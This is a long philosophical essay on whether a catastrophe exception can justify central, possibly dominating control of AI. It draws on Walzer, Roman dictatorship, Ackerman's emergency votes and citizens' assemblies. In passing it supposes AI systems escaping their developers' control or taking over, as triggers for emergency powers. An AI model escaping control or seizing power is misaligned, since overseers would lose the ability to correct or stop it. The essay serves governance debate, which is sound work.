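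| Risk of permanent tyranny under control | Control is worse if tyranny is more than this many times as bad as extinction |
|---|---|
| 3% | 4 |
| 4% | 2 |
| 7% | 0.8 |
| 12% | 0.4 |

Central control might even reduce the risk of tyranny. Carlsmith points out that unrestrained AI development could also concentrate power in one company or government, and that slower development would give people more time to protect checks and balances. If control made both extinction and tyranny less likely, there would be no trade-off between them. But Carlsmith also warns that democracies that restrained themselves could lose their lead to authoritarian states, which might then impose tyranny from abroad.

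The value of t is hard to settle because tyranny needn't be cruel. An unaccountable world authority that nobody could ever remove would be a permanent tyranny from its first day, even if it governed kindly. The probability of tyranny would then be 94% rather than 7%, since everyone who escaped extinction would live under it. On the same figures for extinction, central control would be worse than no control if this tyranny were more than about 4% as bad as extinction. Life under a kind authority might be no worse than that, but a republican would be unlikely to agree.

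Any choice of t also raises the question of who should make it. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) use the term "response risk" for the danger that efforts to prevent a catastrophe do more harm than good, and say that the study of existential risk currently creates a lot of it. They object that the field's most influential definition of existential catastrophe includes any permanent failure to reach a high level of technology. Humanity would meet that definition even if it lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology. A permanent ban on superintelligence might also meet it, even though supporters of a ban want to prevent an existential catastrophe.

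Cremer and Kemp would separate the study of extinction from judgements about which kinds of society are good, and give the public more say in those judgements. This wouldn't produce a correct value of t. But if a small group imposed its own value on everyone and used it to decide whether to dominate them, people would have another reason to complain of domination.

### An exception that both sides can use

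If preventing a catastrophe can justify infringing a constraint, then preventing permanent tyranny can too. A government might argue that it may dominate people to save them from extinction, while its opponents might argue that they may break the law, sabotage its data centres or leak its most powerful models to save people from permanent tyranny. The possibility of catastrophe alone can't settle the matter, because each side can point to a catastrophe it is trying to prevent.

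Opponents of a central authority have to pass the same tests of effectiveness and necessity as the authority itself. An engineer who leaked a dangerous model to break the authority's monopoly might well cause the extinction it was trying to prevent. If voters or judges could still remove the authority, its opponents would have to try elections or the courts first.

Even so, the symmetry helps the objector more than the defender. The threshold applies to the harm that control averts minus the harm it causes, which includes the added risk of tyranny. In the example, control prevents 328 million expected deaths and causes expected harm equal to 410 million times t. When the two are about equal, the net harm averted is too small to meet the threshold, so the constraint prevails.

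How much this matters depends on the threshold. For licensing, with its invented threshold of 1 million, the critical value of t, above which control is impermissible, stays close to 0.8. With a threshold of 100 million, it falls to about 0.56. A worldwide authority with a threshold of 1 billion would be impermissible whatever the value of t, because 328 million is already below that threshold.

A defender can reply that people who race ahead also wrong everyone they endanger. But an accountable court can stop them with little risk of permanent tyranny, so the reply best supports accountable control, which least needs the catastrophe exception.

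### The reply that tyranny may end

Many people think that extinction must be worse than tyranny because it is final. People living under a tyrant might overthrow or outlast him, and their descendants might live well. A permanent tyranny by definition never ends, but nobody could tell at the start whether a tyranny would be permanent. The 7% in the example should therefore be divided between permanent and temporary tyrannies.

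Suppose that a permanent tyranny is 1.2 times as bad as extinction and a temporary one is 0.2 times as bad. If half of tyrannies were temporary, they would be 0.7 times as bad as extinction on average, and control would be better overall. If only a third were, the average would be about 0.87, and control would be worse. The dividing line is at 40%, where the average is 0.8. The possibility of escape therefore counts in favour of control, but settles the question only if escape is likely enough.

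Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich lasted less than 13 years, and China began to open up soon after Mao's death, but Caplan asked on Econlib (2005) whether these regimes were short-lived by nature or only by accident. All of them had outside enemies or freer neighbours, so their collapse is weak evidence that a world regime with neither would collapse too. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted by 80,000 Hours, notes that the internet and encryption have given rebels new tools, but thinks there is a credible chance that technology will favour the rulers.

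Ord also argues that a tyranny that eventually ends could, like extinction, destroy most of what humanity's future could have been. This would happen if it left humanity so damaged that collapse was more likely than recovery. He contrasts this with a dark age that leaves humanity's future prospects intact. A world regime that exhausted its people or built the weapons Tabarrok expects might last until humanity went extinct.

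The reply is most convincing when control leaves people a realistic way out, such as a rival state or a court that can still overrule the controllers. It is least convincing for a single worldwide authority, which would remove the outside pressures that helped end earlier tyrannies.

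## Emergency powers that end and control that does not

Janik's emergency ends once he removes the detonator, because the bombs can no longer go off. Philosophers usually test thresholds on cases like his, where one act at one moment has a result everyone can see. But domination lasts as long as somebody holds the power, and control of AI might have to last as long as people have computers, since nobody can un-invent the methods for building a superintelligence.

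A long emergency is hard to judge while it is still going on. Suppose an authority has controlled AI for ten years without a disaster. Its officials will say that control worked, its critics will say that there was never any danger, and both sides would have predicted this outcome.

The length of the term also affects whether an authority meets a fixed threshold. Suppose AI carries a 1.5% risk of extinction each year, which a worldwide authority would remove. Over one year the authority would prevent 123 million expected deaths, far short of the invented threshold of 1 billion. Over ten years the risk is about 14%, or 1.15 billion expected deaths, so the authority would qualify. A government could then justify ten years of unchecked power but not one, which is absurd. Letting the threshold rise with the length of the term, for instance by 100 million deaths per year, would fix this. The authority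 would qualify for the first year, then have to qualify again for the second using the latest estimates. If the yearly risk had fallen to 1%, the authority would prevent only 82 million expected deaths and would have to stop.

### Supreme emergency

Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) contains the best-known catastrophe exception in the ethics of war. He took its name, "supreme emergency", from Winston Churchill, who used the phrase to describe Britain's position in 1939. Walzer thinks it was still an exaggeration then. For the exception to apply, the danger must be imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind, such as the enslavement or massacre of a people rather than the loss of some territory or the payment of an indemnity.

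Walzer's example is Britain's decision to bomb German cities. After the fall of France in 1940, Britain could attack Germany only with bombers, which at night could not reliably hit anything smaller than a fairly large city. A 1941 study found that only a third of the planes that managed to attack dropped their bombs within five miles of the aiming point. Britain therefore had to choose between killing civilians and giving up its bombing offensive. Walzer describes the choice as a wager of a "determinate crime" against an "immeasurable evil", and thinks that leaders who had looked hard for alternatives could make that wager.

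Walzer allows the bombing of German cities only until the summer of 1942. By that July, as Churchill himself said, the Russian armies and American entry into the war had opened other ways to win. The raids went on until the spring of 1945, and most of the civilians they killed died after the justification no longer applied. Defenders of the later raids argued that bombing would end the war sooner and save lives overall. Walzer rejects this because a quicker victory is not the same as escape from disaster. An authority that took control of AI to prevent extinction would probably change its argument in a similar way, finding that its power was also useful for managing unemployment or keeping prices stable.

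The atomic bomb is an even closer parallel. Many of the scientists who urged the United States to build it were refugees who feared that Hitler would get one first. In November 1944 they learned that the Germans had made little progress. Their emergency was over, but they no longer controlled the programme, and the American government used the bomb on Japan.

Walzer also insists that an emergency overrides the rights of innocent people without cancelling them. Leaders who bomb a city must accept what he calls "the burdens of criminality", and they may not make it easier for themselves by pretending that the victims were all Nazis. This resembles Johnson's tragic-remorse, but it also matters for how long an emergency lasts. Somebody would have to restore a cancelled right afterwards, whereas an overridden right applies again as soon as the emergency ends. The people who want to continue the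 emergency, rather than those who want to end it, therefore have to justify themselves.

Walzer's chapter on nuclear weapons seems to abandon the time limit. "Supreme emergency has become a permanent condition", he writes, and he reluctantly accepts the threat to kill millions of innocent people because suspicious states may have no other practical way to prevent nuclear war. But he thinks people tolerate deterrence partly because it doesn't restrict their lives. Russians and Americans lived normally while the missiles pointed at them, and Walzer doubts that anyone would have accepted the policy for long if it had meant restraining millions of people. Permanent control of AI might require such restraint if it came to cover ordinary computers.

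### When waiting removes the chance to act

Forecasts disagree about whether extinction from AI is imminent. Kornbluh (2026) reports in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that Paul Christiano's warning of an AI takeover covers the next six to twelve months, while many other forecasts run to 2100. If Christiano is right, the danger may be as close as a German victory was in 1940, but it is much less definite, because Britain knew its enemy and where his armies were.

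Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, distinguish threats from risks. A threat is impending and leads to harm through a direct chain of causes. A risk consists of conditions that make some future harm possible, and such conditions are everywhere. Emergency measures against a threat can end when the threat ends, while measures against a risk tend to spread and become part of ordinary politics. Extinction from AI is still mostly a risk in this sense.

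Imminence matters in practice because people facing a distant danger have time to find out whether it is real and to try gentler measures first. An act that isn't urgent is therefore usually unnecessary. But a distant danger can still require immediate action, as when someone has swallowed a poison that will kill them in a year and the only antidote will be gone by tonight.

AI could be like this. If Miotti is right that monitoring may soon become impossible, a government that waited until a superintelligence was nearly finished might no longer be able to stop it. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever similarly says that the world can manage the risks only if it builds the tools for slowing the riskiest work before it needs them. On this view, the last chance to prevent the harm must be imminent, even if the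 harm itself is not.

That test suits slow dangers better than Walzer's, but it is also easier to abuse. People cannot see the last chance to act approaching the way they can see an army at the border, so a government that wants power can claim every year that this is the last year in which it could act. Anthropic's draft bill avoids this problem by requiring an imminent threat, but that requirement also forbids its emergency order in a case like the poison.

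In the 2006 preface to his book, Walzer rejects the American argument for invading Iraq in 2003 because it rested on what Saddam Hussein's regime might do, not on what it was doing. He thinks the embargo, weapons inspections and no-fly zones were much easier to justify, though they were also preventive. The same reasoning suggests that the earlier a government acts against AI, the milder its action should be. A government with years to spare may register chips, develop ways to verify a pause and give courts the power to order one. Similarly, the 1,386 employees requested technical and governance tools for slowing development, not an immediate slowdown.

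A republican can't be entirely happy with this, because whoever holds a tool for stopping every laboratory has power over them even without using it. So the checks on that power have to be in place from the start. Walzer draws a lesson from the containment of Iraq, which began as a joint effort but ended with the United States doing almost all the work. That left one government free to abandon containment and go to war. If several countries monitored AI chips together, none of them could easily abuse the monitoring or shut it down alone.

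### The Roman dictatorship

Emergency power is part of the republican tradition, since the Roman Republic had a special office for it. The constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman explains in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) that in a crisis the Senate could propose that the two consuls, the chief magistrates, appoint a dictator. The consul who made the appointment could not choose himself. Because the consuls would be handing over their own power, they had strong reason to refuse unless the danger was real.

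A Roman dictator had vast military and police powers, including the power of life and death, but he depended on the Senate for money and could not start an offensive war. He could serve for at most six months, and his term could not be renewed. Rome appointed about ninety dictators over three centuries, and according to Ackerman none exceeded the term limit.

Niccolò Machiavelli defended the Roman dictatorship in his *Discourses on Livy*, published in 1531. He argued that ordinary republican procedures are slow, so a republic without a legal emergency power must either obey its laws and perish or break them to survive. He thought that breaking them was dangerous even for a good reason, because it sets a precedent that others will use for bad ones. He blamed the loss of Roman liberty on the long extensions of military commands rather than on the dictatorship, because the extensions gave generals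 time to win their soldiers' loyalty away from the state.

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau agreed that inflexible laws can ruin a state, and added that a dictator may suspend laws but not make them. He wanted the dictator's term to be short and impossible to extend. He wrote that Roman dictators had only enough time to deal with the crisis, not to think up other projects.

The two most famous dictators ignored these limits. Lucius Cornelius Sulla won a civil war in 82 BC and became dictator, a title no one in Rome had held for 120 years. He took it with no end date and a commission to write laws and reorganize the state. He published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward. He eventually resigned, but he had shown that a dictator could rule without the old limits. Julius Caesar became dictator for ten years in 46 BC and for life in 44 BC, shortly before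 a group of senators murdered him.

| Limit | Traditional dictator | Sulla | An AI authority that kept the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | By a consul, who could not choose himself | By an interim magistrate, at Sulla's suggestion | By people who may not serve in it |
| Task | One crisis | Writing laws and reorganizing the state | Stopping training runs above a set size |
| Term | Six months | No limit | A fixed date |
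| Money | From the Senate | Partly from his victims' estates | From a legislature that can refuse |

The row on money matters because an authority that sold the services of its own superintelligence would not need a budget from anyone. The task matters just as much, since a mandate to "manage the transition to advanced AI" would be closer to Sulla's commission than to the traditional one.

Sulla and Caesar can be used to argue that emergency offices are dangerous because they give an ambitious man a respectable title. Machiavelli drew the opposite conclusion, that men with private armies would have taken power under some other title. He is probably right about Rome, but that is not very reassuring about AI, because an authority that builds superintelligence might have something more powerful than an army.

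### Votes that get harder to win

Ackerman thinks the Roman model is impractical today, because a country lucky enough to have a Churchill should not replace him just when it needs him. He keeps its aim but replaces the rigid term with votes. A president or prime minister could declare an emergency alone for a week, or for two if the legislature was not sitting. A simple majority could then extend it for two or three months. The next two months would require 60% of the vote, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%.

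The rising vote requirement gives smaller and smaller minorities a veto, so a governing party can't prolong an emergency for its own benefit. It should also make officials behave better, since they will soon need their opponents' votes. An expiry date alone is a much weaker limit. Ackerman notes that an emergency in Israel lasts at most a year, but a simple majority can renew it indefinitely, and the country has been in an official state of emergency since its creation.

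Ackerman compares his scheme with a proposal from two other lawyers, Oren Gross and Mark Tushnet, who would let officials break the law openly in a crisis and then face punishment unless the public forgave them. This fits Walzer's idea that the leader accepts the burdens of criminality, and it keeps emergency powers out of the law. Ackerman objects that officials who treat lawbreaking as a virtue may stir up more panic and never stop. The proposal also suits a single act better than a standing authority, which would still be in power when the public judged it. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, are sceptical of all such talk of leaving the Constitution behind in times of grave peril.

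Ackerman designed his scheme for terrorism. He thinks attacks like those of September 11 cause panic without threatening the existence of the state, and panic fades. The danger from AI may instead grow. If his scheme were applied to AI, then after about seven months 21 legislators out of 100 could end control even if the other 79 believed it was keeping everyone alive. The 21 might be right to end it, or they might have taken money from AI laboratories.

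The best answer is to keep some control in place when the vote fails. An emergency authority could hold wide discretion for a few months while the legislature wrote an ordinary law with licences, inspections and appeals. A lost vote would end the discretion but not the law. The steep majorities would apply only to the unchecked discretion.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until federal safeguards are in place, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Ending the pause on a condition instead of a date ties it more closely to the danger, but somebody has to decide when the safeguards are good enough, and officials who want to keep their role can always find another flaw. A law could combine the two by ending the pause on a fixed date unless the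 legislature voted that the safeguards were still missing.

### Who may declare the threshold crossed

The German jurist Carl Schmitt wrote, "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." Ackerman counts him among the fascist thinkers who used emergency powers to attack liberal democracy, but one can reject Schmitt's politics and still accept the warning. Hobson and Corry apply it to existential risk, arguing that whoever defines humanity as the thing to protect, and chooses how to protect it, gains power by doing so.

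With AI, the people who know most also have the most to gain. A laboratory can see its own test results before anyone else, and it makes money if it reports that all is well. A leading laboratory could also profit from an emergency that stopped its rivals. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) complains that a handful of executives and officials make the decisions, and that money and politics push them to go faster. In September, President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI, wins". In five national polls collected in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026), 55% to 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

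The Roman rule stops people from declaring an emergency to gain power, but it doesn't address what is now the more obvious problem, which is people refusing to declare one because they would lose by it. The rules should therefore make it easy to raise the question of whether there is an emergency, while still making it hard to keep the power. An outside evaluator, or a fifth of a legislature, could force a public hearing. A court or the full legislature would then decide, and nobody who took part in the decision could run the resulting authority. Ackerman would also put opposition parties in charge of the committees that oversee an emergency, because a government that needs votes has a strong motive to hide its mistakes.

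No national court can solve the problem between countries. *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* raises the question of whether one's enemies may also use Walzer's idea. If they may, Washington and Beijing could each treat the other's superintelligence project as a supreme emergency, and each would judge its own case.

In September 2026, the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposed a citizens' assembly to act as judge in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026). The assembly would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of both the laboratories and national governments. Like Carlsmith, Landemore and Tang think rivals who trusted one another could slow down without an enforcer. They see the problem as a lack of assurance between rivals, so they don't think a single world power is necessary.

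Assurance requires verification and a witness everyone trusts. Anthropic and OpenAI had just promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. But the laboratories would hire these evaluators and define the risk thresholds themselves. As Landemore and Tang say, that arrangement cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government.

An assembly of ordinary people has the same advantage as the consul who could not appoint himself, provided its members return to private life afterwards. It would also test what leaders say about public opinion. Churchill claimed, without asking Londoners, that they would vote overwhelmingly against an agreement to stop bombing cities. In a 1941 poll that Walzer cites, only 45% of people in central London wanted reprisal raids, compared with about three-quarters in rural northern areas that the Germans had barely bombed.

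But assemblies are slow, and they depend on experts for their facts. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that they are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident or choosing the response to one. They could set limits on emergency action beforehand and judge afterwards whether officials had kept to them. This division of work seems right. For example, an assembly could decide in advance that a system's escape from its developer's control crosses the threshold, and leave a court to decide whether an escape had happened.

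The other weakness is that an assembly may have no power to enforce what it decides. In an earlier essay, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore describes a worldwide consultation that ends in a global assembly and produces a set of principles. No court could enforce them, and their influence would grow over decades, as that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did. Such principles may embarrass an authority over AI, but they don't stop it from acting at will. An assembly would be a real check only if the authority's powers expired unless the assembly agreed to extend them.

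### Does a checked power still dominate?

A defender of central control may say that the discussion of thresholds was unnecessary, because an authority can't act at will or with impunity if it has an expiry date, is subject to a court and a legislature can close it down. On this view, such an authority dominates nobody in Pettit's sense and so needs no exception.

This is true of a court order against one model, and it can even be true of a permanent ban on superintelligence. Laws against murder never expire, but they dominate nobody because officials can't decide at will whom they cover. An end date therefore matters more for discretionary powers than for rules.

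An end date alone does not stop emergency power from wronging the people under it. A Roman dictator could put citizens to death during his six-month term, and a slave whose master must free him next month is still a slave now. A short term makes the wrong smaller, which lowers the threshold of catastrophe needed to excuse it, but the wrong still needs an excuse.

The people subject to an emergency power also have to control the checks on it. If Congress has to renew an authority that governs AI everywhere, Americans have some control over it but Kenyans have none. A council of governments would be better, but it would do little for people whose own government isn't accountable to them.

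Checks also don't help if the authority can ignore them. Rome still had a Senate under Sulla, but Sulla had the army. A court can restrain an agency that has only inspectors, because the police will enforce the court's judgement. An authority with the world's only superintelligence might obey the court only by choice, like a master who chooses to be kind. Whatever its charter said, such an authority would still need the exception, which would have to cover a power that could become a permanent tyranny.

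Even effective checks are risky, because a court or legislature that can end control can end it too soon, and nobody can correct that mistake after an extinction. Making control harder to end reduces this risk but brings back the domination. The risk seems worth taking for a licensing scheme, because a legislature that repealed it could usually pass it again when the evidence changed. Even with such a scheme, some official may have to shut down a laboratory before any court or legislature can meet. The exception would still be necessary for that official's emergency power, which Ackerman's rules would limit to two weeks.

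## Whether the exception makes the objection depend on evidence

If someone thinks central control would be wrong whatever its results, a laboratory's report that its newest AI system had tried to escape wouldn't change her opinion of a worldwide authority. Once she accepts an exception for catastrophe, she has to consider such reports, because they may bear on whether the exception applies.

Her objection always depended on facts about who could appeal against the controllers or remove them, because without those facts she couldn't tell whether the controllers would dominate anyone. With the exception, it also depends on facts about results.

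### Which parts are evidence

Let r be the chance that AI causes extinction if nobody controls it, e the share of that risk that control would remove, N the number of people alive, and T the threshold for the form of control in question. Leaving aside any harm that control causes, it is permissible if

r × e × N > T.

The probability of the catastrophe, its death toll and the benefit of centralized control are questions of evidence. The threshold T is a value judgement, because no experiment can measure how many deaths it takes to justify dominating people. Cook (2017), in *Deontologists Can Be Moderate*, holds that a moral theorist must decide how stringent a constraint is before asking what could override it. On his view, the stringency belongs to the constraint itself and doesn't depend on consequences.

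The division isn't perfectly clean, because facts about institutions help to determine which threshold applies. An authority that a court could dissolve wrongs people less than one that nobody could remove. But how high the threshold should be for a wrong of a given gravity is a value judgement, and so is how sure people must be before they act. Thomas Nagel, whom Cook quotes, would keep absolute restrictions unless the case against them is "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain". Extinction is weighty enough, but nobody is extremely certain of it, so someone who adopts Nagel's standard can oppose a worldwide authority today without disputing any forecast.

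Below the threshold, evidence of ordinary benefits still doesn't count. Suppose the threshold for a licensing scheme is 1 million expected deaths and the best study finds that the scheme would prevent 100,000. The scheme is wrong, and it remains wrong if a better study raises the figure to 900,000, but it becomes permissible if a third study raises the figure to 1.1 million. Someone comparing costs and benefits would have taken all three studies into account. But the objector has to look at the studies to know whether the figure is 100,000 or 1.1 million, so she may disregard a small benefit only after finding out that it is small.

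### Two disagreements and an absolutist

Five people are deciding whether to support a single worldwide authority over AI. The figures are invented, and the expected deaths prevented are net of any harm the authority would cause.

| | Threshold in deaths | Expected cut in extinction risk | Expected deaths prevented | Is the authority permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 billion | 15 percentage points | 1.23 billion | Yes |
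| Owen | 1 billion | 2 points | 164 million | No |
| Greta | 1 billion | 5 points | 410 million | No |
| Paul | 100 million | 5 points | 410 million | Yes |
| Ines | None | Any | Any | No |

Ruth and Owen have the same threshold but disagree about how large the risk from AI is. Ruth puts the risk of extinction at 20% and expects the authority to remove three-quarters of it. Owen puts it at 2%, so even removing all of it would fall far short of the threshold.

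Evidence could in principle settle this dispute. Owen might change his mind if developers repeatedly lost control of their systems despite serious precautions, and Ruth might change hers if somebody found a reliable way to check a system's goals before running it. They would also need evidence about how well the authority would work. If Owen came to believe the risk was 20% but thought hidden projects would leave half of it in place, the authority would prevent 820 million expected deaths, and he would still object. Inspectors could test their ability to find hidden projects by asking a friendly team to hide chips and then searching for them.

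Ruth and Owen only have to agree on whether the authority would cut the risk by more than about 12 percentage points. Current estimates of the risk differ so widely that they may never agree even on that. But they already agree about licensing, because a scheme that removed a hundredth of the 2% risk that Owen estimates would meet a threshold of 1 million.

Greta and Paul agree that the risk is 10% and that the authority would halve it, but Paul's threshold is a tenth of Greta's. No discovery about AI will show which is right. They could use reflective equilibrium, the method Johnson recommends for locating thresholds, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about particular cases until they fit together. Greta might ask whether Paul would accept an equally unaccountable world authority over food and medicine if it prevented 150 million deaths from heart disease. If he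 wouldn't, he has to raise his threshold or explain why deaths from AI are different. Paul might ask whether Greta would reject the authority even if AI were certain to kill 900 million people without it. If she wouldn't, her threshold is too high. Either could accept the uncomfortable answer, so these arguments don't prove either threshold right, though people do change their minds in response to them.

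Evidence could also make their disagreement about thresholds irrelevant without resolving it. Both would reject the authority if they estimated that it would cut the risk by less than about 1.2 points, and both would accept it if they estimated a cut of more than about 12 points.

Ines is an absolutist, so she could accept all of Ruth's estimates and still object. As Emet points out in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value*, an absolute restriction on killing would hold even if breaking it were the only way to save all sentient life in the universe. Emet finds this implausible, but that is an argument against absolutism, not an empirical finding. No finding about extinction could change Ines's mind, but a finding about institutions could, if it showed that the people under the authority would control it and that it would therefore dominate nobody.

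Owen, Greta and Ines would all vote against the authority, but persuading each of them would take a different argument. Alarming test results might persuade Owen, but they would have to be extremely alarming to persuade Greta, and they would not persuade Ines at all. Many people who object to central control on grounds of freedom spend most of their time disputing forecasts, which suggests that they are more like Owen than Ines.

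### Imitating a threshold

Some philosophers think that anyone who accepts a threshold is already a consequentialist, someone who judges acts only by their outcomes. One version of this charge draws on an idea of the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen. Consequentialists usually rank outcomes the same way for everybody. *Against Evaluator Relativity* (Regan 1983) explains that Sen explored letting the ranking differ from person to person, so that Jones could give extra weight to his own children and Smith to his. Sen didn't recommend such a theory, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theory of this kind can perhaps match every verdict of a sliding threshold.

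To see how, suppose an official can prevent harm A by setting up an authority that causes harm C. Now tell her to treat her own act of dominating people as a further harm of size T(g), where g is the gravity of the wrong. The total harm is C + T(g) if she sets up the authority and A if she doesn't, so she should set it up only if

C + T(g) < A.

Rearranging this gives A − C > T(g), which is the sliding threshold. The extra weight applies only to domination that she brings about herself. Suppose two other governments are about to set up similar authorities, and she can stop them only by setting up her own. If all domination counted equally, whoever brought it about, she should go ahead, since one authority is better than two. If the domination she brings about gets enough extra weight, she should refuse, as a constraint requires.

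The imitation proves less than it seems to, because it works on absolutism too. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* gives the example of an absolute ban on lying, which a consequentialist can reproduce by telling each person to treat their own lies as infinitely bad. If imitation were enough to make a theory consequentialist, an absolutist like Ines would also be a consequentialist.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* also shows how to go in the other direction and rewrite utilitarianism as a Kantian theory, by assuming that an act respects humanity exactly when it produces the most pleasure. Jamie Dreier concludes that theories with the same verdicts are the same view in different notations, like a temperature given in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. If he is right, an objector loses nothing when somebody rewrites her view as consequentialism.

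Regan thinks there is a real difference, because a ranking that varies from person to person can't explain why an act is right. Sen had compared moral judgement to looking at Mount Everest, which may be beautiful from the south but not from the east. Regan replies that different patterns of light reach the two viewers, whereas when a boy breaks his leg, his father and a stranger are judging the same injury. If Regan is right, the extra harm in the official's calculation reflects the fact that domination is wrong but doesn't explain why.

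Portmore argues instead, in *Consequentializing Constraints*, that constraints fit better into a consequentialist theory of this kind than into the usual account of side constraints. One defence is that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. Christopher Howard objects that this makes the ban on killing depend on the killer's self-indulgent wish to avoid doing wrong themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a consequentialist can base the preference against killing on the value of the victim. A republican should insist on that reply, because the complaint about domination belongs to the people under the power and doesn't depend on whether the official avoids wrongdoing.

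Applying Greta's view takes the same evidence as applying its consequentialist imitation, since the two agree about every case. Both differ from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. On Greta's figures, an ordinary consequentialist would set up the authority to prevent 410 million expected deaths, while Greta and someone who held the imitation would refuse.

The freedom-based objection would depend entirely on evidence about outcomes if the constraint against domination were only a rule of thumb. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways to understand a duty that can be overridden. The duty may only help people work out what they ought to do, or it may keep some force even when overridden, so that people who override it owe an apology or compensation. If "don't dominate people" only helps officials avoid bad outcomes, they should drop it whenever they have good evidence about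 those outcomes.

### Deontologist or pluralist?

Smilansky (2003), in *Can Deontologists Be Moderate?*, makes a different charge. He thinks deontology "conceptually needs to be overriding", so a person who lets constraints win in some cases and consequences in others is a pluralist rather than a deontologist. He accepts that the authorities might be right to punish an innocent person if terrorists would otherwise destroy a city, but denies that anyone could make that decision *as* a deontologist.

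Cook replies that constraints weigh far more than consequences. He treats Nagel's figure of fifty lives for one killing as a ratio of about 50 to 1, and concedes that a theorist with a ratio of 70 to 30 would have trouble calling the view deontology. He also thinks that constraints guide people through everyday life, mostly without deliberation, and that consequences matter only when they are close to a threshold, which is rare.

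If the threshold is 1 million deaths, the danger of extinction from AI would override the constraint against licensing almost every time anyone took that danger seriously. Cook can answer that a constraint still has enormous weight if it takes a million deaths to override it, and that only the stakes are unusual. That seems right, but it means that an objector can't reassure people by saying that exceptions are rare.

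Cook also thinks that infringements are partly wrong even past the threshold, while allowing a disaster is wrong only past it. This asymmetry gives constraints a special place. But it also implies that if Greta blocked the authority and 410 million expected deaths went unprevented, her choice would not be wrong in any respect, which is hard to believe.

Johnson avoids this by deriving both the constraint and the threshold from respect for people. If a theorist instead weighed people's dignity against their welfare as equals, someone who refused to murder one person to save two should feel something like remorse for the lost welfare. Johnson finds that suspect and prefers to rely on two aspects of dignity. Frances Kamm calls a person "inviolable" to the extent that others may not harm her, and Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen calls a person "unignorable" to the extent that others may not allow her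 to be harmed. A threshold makes everyone a little less inviolable and more unignorable.

An objector who accepts this considers evidence about extinction for the same reason that she objects to domination: she respects each person affected. On Johnson's account, the loss of an entire species of tree couldn't count directly towards a threshold, although its effects on people could. By the same reasoning, a country's lead in AI wouldn't count unless losing it would harm somebody. Smilansky could still ask how to weigh being inviolable against being unignorable, and Johnson admits that this remains to be worked out.

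The label makes little difference, because a pluralist who gives domination as much weight as Greta does would reject the same schemes. But under either label, Greta can no longer say that control is wrong regardless of its results.

### Reasons that shut out other reasons

Raz's "protected reasons" might explain why a catastrophe can override the constraint when smaller benefits can't. They are protected by an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act for certain other reasons. In Raz's example, Colin has promised to consider only his son's interests when choosing a school. Paying private school fees would prevent Colin from writing a book, which is a good reason to choose a state school, but his promise excludes it. He can still consider whether his son would be miserable at the private school. Moore writes in *Requiem for a Concept* that Raz used the idea with little change for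 fifty years, and applied it to promises and to the authority of law.

Heuer (2023) explains in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons* that an obligation of this kind can still give way. If you have promised to meet a friend for lunch and an elderly relative urgently needs help, the need may defeat the promise, even if you have no obligation to help. A constraint against domination could similarly exclude economic growth, military advantage and convenience as reasons for breaking it, but not the survival of the people it protects. Faster economic growth could then never justify a minister in setting up an unchecked authority, however strong the evidence that growth would follow.

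This explains why some *kinds* of evidence don't count, but it doesn't explain the threshold, which separates smaller numbers of deaths from larger ones. A constraint could exclude deaths up to a million and count them above that number, but this merely restates the threshold. Some of Raz's critics would let an excluded reason prevail if it is weighty enough. That gives the right answer about extinction, but it relies on the weighing that exclusion was supposed to replace.

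Exclusion is more useful for judging motives. Raz described exclusionary reasons as reasons not to be *moved* by certain considerations, so an official may know that control would help the economy as long as that isn't why she supports it. Suppose extinction is a real danger and a government takes control of AI mainly to beat a rival country. Its action may pass the threshold test, but the government has acted for an excluded reason, and people should expect it to keep its power for the same reason once the danger has passed.

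### What the objection still does

Suppose the objector loses the argument about extinction, and a legislature starts drafting a law to license AI. She can still ask, for each power in the draft, whether removing it would raise the risk of extinction. A power to inspect chips would probably stay. A power to steer contracts to favoured companies, or to restrict AI to protect jobs, would have to be removed if it let officials dominate people, unless it was needed to prevent some other catastrophe. An ordinary consequentialist would keep either of these last two powers if it did slightly more good than harm.

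She can also demand the least dominating means. Under the principle Lee-Stronach calls "Moral Dominance", if two acts are equally good but one is less wrongful, only the less wrongful one is permissible in a choice between them. If licensing would cut the risk of extinction by 3 points with or without a right of appeal, only the version with appeals is permissible. Someone who cared only about how officials treated people would have no preference between the two if the officials behaved well.

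The principle doesn't apply if the version without appeals is slightly more effective. If that version would cut the risk by 3.01 percentage points, the extra hundredth of a point would prevent 820,000 expected deaths. That is a very large number of deaths to accept for a right of appeal, but it is below the threshold of 1 million, so the objector would still insist on appeals.

Besides owing people regret and restoration, the controllers would have a duty to let them examine the evidence, because the exception depends on it. Otherwise nobody outside the authority can tell whether the exception still applies.

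This duty is easy to neglect, because an authority over AI would also control most research on the danger. It would decide who could run experiments on advanced systems, and it could keep the results secret. It could stay in power without lying, by refusing permission for any study that might show the danger had passed. Independent researchers, including its critics, therefore need funding and access to the systems, and the authority should not be able to withdraw either. Some findings would be too dangerous to publish, but researchers whom the authority did not choose should still be able to check them.
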